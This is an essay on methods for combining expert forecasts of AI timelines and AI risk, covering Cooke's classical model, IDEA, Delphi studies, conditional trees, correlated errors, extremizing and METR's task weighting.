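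A short test would still be useful. Somebody who repeatedly underestimates a year of progress is probably assuming the wrong growth rate, which also distorts their estimate of a distant date. Cotra's biological anchors went wrong in this way. A test can also identify people like Cleo, whose ranges are always too narrow, and there is no obvious reason for that habit to disappear when the question is about 2045.

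But a forecast decades ahead also depends on things that hardly affect the coming year, such as whether training data or investment will run out, and how capable a system has to be to count as AGI. Forecasting skill doesn't always carry over even between short-range subjects. In the 2022 tournament, for example, the superforecasters' forecasts of training costs were too low.

The best test questions would therefore resemble the final question more than benchmarks do. They could ask how much of a company's programming AI does without supervision, or how many months a research project takes with and without AI. Older surveys could provide tests over longer periods, since AI has now done many of the tasks that researchers gave dates for in 2016. But those surveys would help little in weighting individuals. In the 2023 round, for example, each respondent gave dates for only four tasks.

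### Estimate, discuss, estimate again

The IDEA protocol relies on discussion instead of a test. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert studies the question and gives a private estimate. The group then discusses the estimates and the reasons for them. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these second estimates.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use IDEA to estimate how much AI could add to the damage from cyberattacks and other dangers. They ask experts for four numbers on each question: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the first two. Experts choose their own confidence level instead of having to give a 90% range, which is meant to make them less overconfident.

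In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. A typical question was how likely one step of an attack would be to succeed if the criminals had an AI that could solve a particular benchmark task but nothing harder. Each expert had to estimate ten such quantities at five levels of AI ability, which made fifty estimates in each of two rounds. Superforecasters led the online discussion between the rounds.

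The researchers gave the nine experts equal weight. Their simulation repeatedly picks one expert at random and calculates the damage using only that expert's numbers, so each expert's estimates stay together. Suppose one expert expects 10 attacks with a 10% chance of success, and another expects 100 attacks with a 50% chance. The first expects 1 successful attack and the second 50, for an average of 25.5. Averaging the number of attacks and the chance of success separately would give 55 attacks with a 30% chance of success, or 16.5 successful attacks, which matches neither expert's view nor their average.

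Equal weighting also gives mistaken answers the same weight as sound ones. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently having overlooked it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. A few test questions might have shown whether these experts had made a slip or were not paying attention.

Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as people might if they took the others' disagreement seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with an average of 0.38. They rightly don't treat it as a measure of accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong. Using it to set weights would reward experts for agreeing with the majority.

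Murray and colleagues had a better check for the experts who reviewed the baseline figures. Before sending one reviewer twelve probabilities, they falsified three of them, along with the reasons given for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. The test involved only one person, but forecasters of AI timelines could easily copy it, for example by putting a false trend in a panel's briefing and seeing who notices.

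### Three anonymous rounds

In a Delphi study, experts answer in several rounds and don't need to meet. Between rounds, the researchers show them the group's answers and reasons without names, so that nobody defers to a famous colleague.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries in autumn 2025. The experts assessed 24 risks from AI over the next five years. For each risk, they distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Before the second and third rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous comments. Their earlier answers were filled in, and they could change or keep them.

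The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if existing practices continue. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

These figures are averages over the experts who rated each risk, with no adjustment for skill. Experts rated only the risks they considered themselves qualified to judge, so they had a weight of zero on the others. Each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may be especially worried about the risks they work on. They also note that their panel had no record of accurate forecasting, and that in earlier research specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did.

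Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. Dropouts can create agreement without anybody changing their mind. If eight panelists say 10% and two say 60%, the average is 20%, but it falls to 10% if those two leave. Nothing indicates that this happened here, but a study can rule it out by reporting the first-round answers of those who left.

The comments showed that experts did not know how to apply the scale of harm to the possible suffering of AI systems, because the scale covered people and institutions. Saeri and colleagues left that risk out of their main charts and warned against taking its low ratings to mean that experts thought it unimportant. The scale was ambiguous in other ways too. A loss of $50 billion fell between two levels, and "authoritarian lock-in" counted as catastrophic alongside a million deaths, although some people would consider lock-in far worse, so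 two experts who both answered 20% may have had very different events in mind.

Large disagreements about catastrophic harm also remained after the three rounds. Saeri and colleagues write that the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" them. A single average hides that disagreement, so anyone using Delphi for AI timelines should publish the spread of dates as well as the middle date.

### A forecast with a fork in 2028

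The Forecasting Research Institute uses disagreement in another way, through conditional trees. Forecasters choose an earlier event that would change their view of a distant outcome. They estimate the chance of that event, then forecast the outcome if it happens and if it doesn't. Each branch can divide again at a later event.

In this example, Ana gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2035 and Ben gives 50%. The earlier event is that AI can reliably complete a month-long software project by the end of 2028.

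| | Chance of the event | AGI by 2035 if it happens | AGI by 2035 if it doesn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 45% | 20% | 30% |
| Ben | 75% | 60% | 20% | 50% |

The overall forecast has to equal the average of the two branches, weighted by the chance of each. For Ana this is 0.4 × 45 + 0.6 × 20 = 30. If a forecaster's numbers don't add up in this way, anyone can point out the mistake without waiting for 2035.

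The table also shows where the 20-point gap comes from. If Ana accepted Ben's 75% for the event and changed nothing else, her forecast would rise to 39%. Nearly half of their disagreement is therefore about software in 2028, and the rest is about how much such software would matter. If the event doesn't happen, both will forecast 20%.

Ana can compare possible events to see which are worth watching. She expects this one to move her forecast by 12 points on average, since it has a 40% chance of raising the forecast by 15 points and a 60% chance of lowering it by 10. She would learn almost nothing from an event that could only move the forecast to 31% or 29%, however much publicity it received.

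A tree can be drawn without trust weights, but its results can help set them. If the event happens, someone who treated Ana and Ben as equally plausible rival models would raise Ben's weight to 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.40) = 65%. This resembles Cooke's use of test questions, except that both forecasters agreed in advance that the question mattered. Their predictions about what follows after 2028 remain untested. People may also revise their forecasts less than they said they would, which is easy to see if they wrote the numbers down.

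### When experts move closer together

The four methods differ in who controls the weights and in how much contact the experts have with one another.

| Method | Who sets the weights | What anyone can check | Contact between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke's classical model | The analyst, through test scores, the choice of questions and the cut-off | Accuracy on the test questions | None needed |
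| IDEA in the cyberattack study | The researchers, who count everyone equally | Nothing, unless they add test questions | Open discussion between two rounds |
| Delphi in the 2026 study | The researchers, who count everyone equally, and the experts, who choose which risks to rate | Nothing, unless they add test questions | Anonymous answers and comments |
| Conditional trees | Nobody, unless someone combines the forecasts | Whether the numbers are consistent, and the chances of the earlier events | Optional |

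None of these methods can directly check weights for a distant event. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes the same difficulty for catastrophes caused by AI, where the events that would show whether an estimate was right have not occurred. It suggests checking parts of a model instead, for example with randomised trials of how much AI helps a novice hacker. For timelines, the nearest equivalents are running trials of how much AI speeds up research and checking estimates for the early forks of a conditional tree.

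Equal weights are easier to defend when nobody has a relevant record, but they are still a choice, and they make the selection of the panel more important. Jackson and colleagues report that few people know both AI and a specialist subject well. Researchers can turn to forecasters with good general records, but it is unclear whether those forecasters can judge, for example, how much a given AI ability would help with one step of a cyberattack. Giving both groups Cooke's test could help answer that question.

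Discussion is most useful when experts have understood a question differently. A LEAP panellist who took the question about a future vote as a request for their own probability could have quickly discovered the mistake. Someone who gave an early date for every task and a much later one for every occupation could have explained what they meant. When people correct errors like these, their answers may move closer together, and the average improves.

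Answers can also converge because one persuasive person has convinced the others, or because people don't like being the outlier. Delphi's anonymity partly protects against the influence of status, but the charts still show everyone where the majority is. In IDEA, the private first estimates record what people thought before they heard from the group.

The spread of the final answers cannot show which of these happened. Suppose three experts predict a benchmark score of 40, 60 and 80, and the true result is 75. If they talk and then say 58, 60 and 62, they agree much more closely, but their average is still 15 points too low. If they say 70, 72 and 77, they have learned something. Whoever runs a panel on AI timelines could ask a few such questions before and after the discussion and score both rounds with Cooke's method. If the experts had merely become more confident, their ranges would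 be narrower the second time and would miss more of the true answers.

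## How to correct for shared evidence

Agreement between two experts should count for more if they saw different evidence. Suppose both start from a 20% chance of AGI by 2035, or odds of 1 to 4, and each finds evidence that multiplies the odds by four, so both report even odds, or 50%. If they found separate evidence, the starting odds should rise sixteenfold, to 4 to 1, or 80%. If they found the same evidence, it should count only once, and the combined estimate should be 50%. Both experts report 50% in either case, so the reports alone don't show whether the evidence was shared.

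One formula covers both. Let O₁ and O₂ be the experts' odds, and let Oₛ be the odds that their common knowledge justifies, including their starting point. If the rest of their evidence has no connection except through the event itself, then

combined odds = O₁ × O₂ ÷ Oₛ

If the experts' evidence is separate, Oₛ is the initial odds of 1/4 and the formula gives odds of 4 to 1. If their evidence is identical, Oₛ is 1 and the formula gives 1 to 1. If the shared evidence only doubles the odds, and each expert's private evidence doubles them again, Oₛ is 1/2 and the formula gives 2 to 1, or 67%. Without the division by Oₛ, the initial odds would be counted twice.

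The combined answer can also be lower than both reports. Suppose public trends alone justify 50%, and two people at different AI companies each say 40% after considering their private information. Their odds are 2 to 3, so the combined odds are 2/3 × 2/3 ÷ 1 = 4/9, or 31%. Each person has a separate reason for doubt, but averaging their reports gives 40%, the same as if only one of them had such a reason.

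The same problem arises with estimates of a quantity. Zeckhauser (1971), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, considers two investigators who estimate the same average from samples of 30 and 40 observations. Ten observations are in both samples, but nobody knows which ten. The investigators have 60 distinct observations, but because they cannot remove the duplicates, even their best combined estimate is only as precise as one from 54.5 observations. The best weights are proportional to the number of observations that only one investigator has, 20 and 30, which gives 0.4 and 0.6. If the larger sample contained all of the smaller one, the smaller would get no weight.

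Forecasters who read each other's work can create the same overlap. Suppose Ana forecasts AGI in 2030. Ben's own evidence points to 2040, but he respects Ana's judgment and reports 2035. Averaging their reports gives mid-2032 and counts Ana's evidence three times as much as Ben's. If their evidence is equally good, the best answer is Ben's 2035, because he has already combined the two. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) models networks of experts who see some of one another's forecasts before reporting their own.

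### Ten experts worth 1.8

Analysts seldom know exactly what evidence experts share, so they often describe the overlap by the correlation between the experts' errors. In *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981), Robert Winkler developed a way to combine forecasts with correlated errors and found the result "quite sensitive to the degree of dependence". Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, asked how many independent sources would be as informative as a given number of dependent ones. Robert Clemen's *Combining Overlapping Information* (1987) covers dependence that comes from shared information, for both yes-or-no data and measured quantities.

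The 1985 result is simplest for n equally good experts. Suppose their errors average zero and have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r. The error of their average then has a variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

The average of k independent experts would have an error variance of σ² ÷ k. Setting the two equal gives the equivalent number of independent experts:

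k = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

For ten experts with r = 0.5, this is 10 ÷ 5.5 = 1.8.

| Correlation between errors | 2 experts | 5 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

If the correlation between experts' errors is r, a group of experts is equivalent to at most 1 ÷ r independent experts, however large the group. Averaging cancels the errors that belong to individual experts but not the error they all share, so at r = 0.5 even a thousand experts are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. A survey of thousands of AI researchers can therefore measure very precisely what researchers think, even if their average forecast is wrong by decades.

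*Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, collects correlations between experts in several fields. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine, who forecast its yearly advertising pages from the same five facts, had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Before putting such a figure into the formula, analysts should check whether it measures correlation between forecasters' answers or between their errors. Answers also correlate when both forecasters are right, but only correlated errors reduce what a second forecaster adds.

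Broomell and Budescu trace agreement among experts to the indicators they use. In their model, each expert takes a weighted average of several indicators, with some random error. If Ana follows only coding tests and Ben only mathematics tests, and neither makes errors, their opinions correlate exactly as much as the tests do. Giving experts different tests to follow therefore helps less than it seems to when scores on those tests rise together. Broomell and Budescu also describe an earlier result by Hogarth, that adding an expert who thinks differently from the panel can help more than adding the one with the best individual record.

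Combining forecasts from several AI systems has the same limit. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between language models' errors and estimated that three models are worth about 1.3 independent forecasters, close to the 1.2 given by the formula. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which more capable models had more strongly correlated errors, so using better models may not make the forecasts more independent.

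### A weight of minus one third

If experts differ in accuracy, correlation also affects how much weight each should get. For two unbiased forecasts whose errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of r, the weight on the first that makes the combined error smallest is

w₁ = (σ₂² − rσ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

The second forecast gets 1 − w₁. Suppose the first is the weaker, with a typical error of 2 against 1, and the correlation is 0.8. Then

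w₁ = (1 − 1.6) ÷ (4 + 1 − 3.2) = −1/3

and the better forecast gets 4/3. If the better forecaster says 2040 and the weaker one says 2046, the combined date is 4/3 × 2040 − 1/3 × 2046 = 2038, earlier than both.

This makes sense because the weaker forecaster tends to make the same mistakes, only larger. If the better one is a year too late, the weaker one will on average be 1.6 years too late. When the weaker forecast is later than the better one, that suggests the better one is also too late, and the negative weight corrects for this. The weight becomes negative whenever r is greater than σ₂ ÷ σ₁, which is 0.5 here. A negative weight results from how the errors are related and doesn't mean that the weaker forecaster is usually wrong about the direction of events. In Zeckhauser's example, by contrast, shared observations can reduce a weight to zero but can't make it negative.

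The correction works only if the assumed correlation is right. The table compares the errors from three ways of combining the forecasts when an analyst assumes a correlation of 0.8 but the true correlation may be lower.

| True correlation | Typical error with weights −1/3 and 4/3 | Better forecast alone | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 1 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 0.3 | 1.30 | 1 | 1.24 |
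| 0 | 1.49 | 1 | 1.12 |

The gain from guessing the correlation correctly is small, about a tenth of the better forecast's error. If the true correlation is 0.3, the supposedly best weights do worse than equal weights.

The weights are even less stable when two experts are similarly accurate and highly correlated. If their typical errors are 1.1 and 1, the less accurate expert should get a weight of 0.04 at a correlation of 0.90 but −0.38 at 0.95. Few people could say which of those correlations is right for two AI forecasters. A panel of ten has 45 pairs, each with its own correlation, and these can't be estimated from past AGI forecasts because none has yet come true or failed.

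Practitioners often prefer equal weights. If experts are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, r, equal weights are the best possible ones for any value of r. An analyst who has no good reason to rank the experts can use equal weights without guessing r, and needs r only to decide how confident to be in the average. For probabilities, *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds that when nearly calibrated experts are highly correlated, the full Bayesian calculation usually gives an answer close to a linear pool's.

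Equal weights still count shared evidence more than once. If nine of ten panellists work from the same model and the tenth has separate evidence, that evidence gets only a tenth of the weight. Cooke's performance weighting doesn't correct this either, because it scores each expert separately, so nine accurate users of one model would all do well. The analyst could first combine the nine forecasts into one and then average it with the tenth, which requires only a judgement about which experts share evidence.

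When an analyst does need a correlation, some evidence favors asking people for it directly. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, found that direct estimates varied less than estimates derived from other kinds of question, and that experience with the subject and training in the method helped somewhat. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* found that averaging several experts' answers generally improved such estimates much more than having one expert use several methods. Kokotajlo's three anchors for the automated coder are an example of one expert using several methods, though the study concerned estimates of correlations, not dates.

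### When to push an average towards 0 or 1

An average can understate what a panel knows even if nobody on it is too cautious. In the opening example with partly shared evidence, the shared part doubles the odds and each expert's private part doubles them again. Averaging the log odds gives 50%, but the correct answer is 67%. With two experts, an average correctly counts the shared part once but counts only half of each private part. This contradicts a common belief, mentioned in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017), that weighted averages do badly because they count shared information too many times. Adding the two experts' evidence counts the private parts correctly but the shared part twice, and gives 80%.

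Forecasters often try to correct an average by extremizing it, which means moving it closer to 0 or 1. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, wanted to know how far to move it. Their partial-information model treats everything that bears on an event as a pool of tiny pieces of evidence, positive if they favor the event and negative if they count against it. The event happens if their sum is positive. Each forecaster sees only part of the pool and reports the event's probability given that part.

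In the simplest version, each of n forecasters uses a share δ of the whole pool, and any two have a fraction λ of their evidence in common. The calculation uses z-scores, which express a probability as a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The best combined forecast is

combined z = average z × m × √((1 − δ) ÷ (1 − mδ)), where m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)λ)

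The number m is Clemen and Winkler's equivalent number of experts, with the overlap λ in place of the correlation r. The table applies the formula to five forecasters whose average forecast is 70% and who each use a tenth of all the evidence.

| Evidence that any two share | Equivalent number | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 70% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 74% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 82% |
| 20% | 2.8 | 95% |
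| None | 5 | 99.98% |

When the forecasters have all used the same evidence, the average of their probabilities needs no adjustment. It should move towards 0 or 1 only to the extent that each of them knows something the others don't.

Satopää and colleagues tested the formula on 123 questions about world events, with forecasts from 44 superforecasters. They estimated δ and λ for each question from its forecasts, without using past results. Forecasts far from 50% suggest well-informed forecasters, and forecasts close together suggest shared evidence. The formula was more accurate than averaging the probabilities, the log odds or the z-scores. But Satopää and colleagues note that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing, since its members are well informed and have already discussed the question.

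For AGI forecasts, the benefit would probably be small. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) tested a more flexible version of the model and found that it improved on averaged log odds by about 21% on questions with little uncertainty left, 17% in a middle group and only 2% on the most uncertain questions, where forecasters have little useful private information to combine.

The model also fits AI timelines badly because it assumes that all disagreement comes from different evidence. Two people with the same evidence can disagree about what counts as AGI or which growth curve to extend. The formula would treat their disagreement as if it came from different evidence and make the combined forecast more extreme.

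The version of extremizing that Satopää and colleagues tested also starts from a probability of 50%. Suppose two experts start from 20%, find separate evidence and both report 40%. Their combined odds are 2/3 × 2/3 ÷ 1/4 = 16/9, or a probability of 64%. Extremizing away from 50% would push the average below 40%, although both experts found evidence that raised their estimates. Anyone who extremizes a forecast of AGI by 2035 therefore has to choose a starting point, and experts are likely to disagree about that as well.

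Knowing that experts have separate evidence may not be enough to combine their estimates. Satopää and colleagues give an abstract example that fits AI well. Suppose one expert has learned that current methods will keep improving, and another that investment will continue. Each gave the other condition a 50% chance, and both report a 60% chance of AGI. If AGI has a 90% chance when both conditions hold and 30% when only one does, the combined estimate is 90%. If the chance is 60% whether one condition holds or both do, the combined estimate is 60%. The experts would have to discuss how their evidence fits together, because their probabilities don't contain that information.

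### Sixteen tasks that count as four

Tasks in a test can overlap, just as experts' evidence can. METR's time horizon comes from about 230 tasks in about 80 families, each with 1 to 20 similar tasks. Counting every task equally would give too much credit to an AI that happened to be good at one large family, but counting every family equally would give 20 similar tasks no more weight than a single task in a family of its own.

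In a March 2026 account of its method, METR gives each task a weight of 1 ÷ √n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. This is a compromise between counting every task equally and counting every family equally. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of 1/4, so the family counts as 4. A family of one counts as 1, and a family of 20 as about 4.5.

The rule can be compared with the formula for experts. A family of n tasks is worth √n independent ones if

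r = 1 ÷ (√n + 1)

METR's square-root rule implies a correlation of 0.2 between tasks in a family of 16 and 0.33 in a family of four. Tasks in large families are thus treated as less alike than tasks in small ones, which may or may not be true. The rule also sets no upper limit on how much a family can count, whereas at a fixed correlation of 0.2 a family of any size would count as at most five tasks. If a family consisted of two copies of one task, the rule would count it as 1.4 tasks when it should count as 1. The square root is a reasonable compromise when the similarity of the tasks hasn't been measured.

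METR also accounts for task families when it estimates uncertainty. It repeatedly draws a random set of families, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task, and recalculates the time horizon each time. Similar tasks therefore tend to enter or leave the sample together. The resulting ranges are wide, often a factor of two in either direction.

Tasks in different families can still have a lot in common. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of almost 12 hours on the full set but 7 hours and 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. METR attributes the difference to the model's high scores on RE-Bench, which has only five tasks in the set, all about optimising a piece of machine-learning work. Each task seems to be in its own family, so the square-root rule doesn't limit their combined influence. Someone who uses the time horizon to forecast an automated coder may want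 those tasks to count heavily, but that is a judgement about importance and should not depend on how METR defined its families.

### RAND's independent methods

In the RAND review, Sarma and colleagues observe that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute models have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and write that this consistency "across independent methods strengthens the signal". Their claim depends on how much evidence the different forecasts share. They add that all the methods have significant limitations.

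The methods certainly differ in how they turn evidence into a date, but they have several sources of evidence in common:

- New AI systems. GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and anyone answering the later survey or forecasting on Metaculus could take it into account. Progress of the same kind feeds into the growth rates in compute models.
- Trends in computing and investment. Compute models use them directly, and survey respondents and forecasters can read about them.
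- Each other's forecasts. People on a forecasting platform can consult both the surveys and the compute models, and Epoch's review found this sort of borrowing among its own sources.
- The same AI tools. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* warns that human forecasts may become less independent as more forecasters use language models in their work.

Investment can also create a feedback loop. Sarma and colleagues say that compute models increasingly shape expectations and investment in AI, while also treating investment as evidence because it represents "informed bets". If an early date in a compute model persuades someone to pay for a larger data centre, the extra spending enters the next model and moves its date earlier. The spending may well bring AGI closer, but the investor's confidence isn't independent confirmation of the model.

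The survey's respondents may have been reacting to widely shared news. Their date for HLMI moved much further between 2022 and 2023 than their dates for individual tasks, which suggests a general impression of rapid progress. Forecasters elsewhere probably had the same impression.

Sarma and colleagues also point out that forecast dates have moved earlier under several definitions of AGI. This is weaker evidence than agreement between methods would be, because the HLMI and full-automation dates come from the same survey. Anything that made its respondents more optimistic could have moved both dates.

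The agreement still makes it unlikely that the shift is an artefact of any one method, since a badly worded survey question cannot change a compute model, and a mistake in the price of chips cannot directly change what researchers say about their field. The evidence that the methods share may also be strong. If three people watch the same machine write a working program, they have one observation between them, but it is still a good reason to revise a forecast. The agreement does not justify counting that observation three times. If the news alone should double the odds of an early date, three methods responding to it should still only double them, whereas three separate pieces of evidence of the same strength would multiply them by eight.

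Researchers could test whether the methods are independent. AI Impacts could ask respondents which forecasts they had read, and compare the dates of those who had read none with the rest. It could also show the latest Metaculus date to a random half of respondents before they answer. A large effect would show that other forecasts can easily sway respondents' dates, though a small one might only mean that most respondents already knew the Metaculus date. Sarma and colleagues recommend bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology, because the field relies on "a narrow set of methods". New disciplines would help most if they also brought new evidence, such as records of how firms' output changes when they adopt AI.

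The most direct test would compare the methods' errors on questions that already have answers. Cotra's model and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament provide a very small example. Both underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve, but only the superforecasters badly underestimated spending on training runs. If surveys, platforms and compute models all forecast a few dozen such quantities at the same time, researchers could estimate the correlation between the methods' errors. At a correlation of 0.2, the three methods would count as 2.1 independent ones, and at 0.8 as only 1.2.
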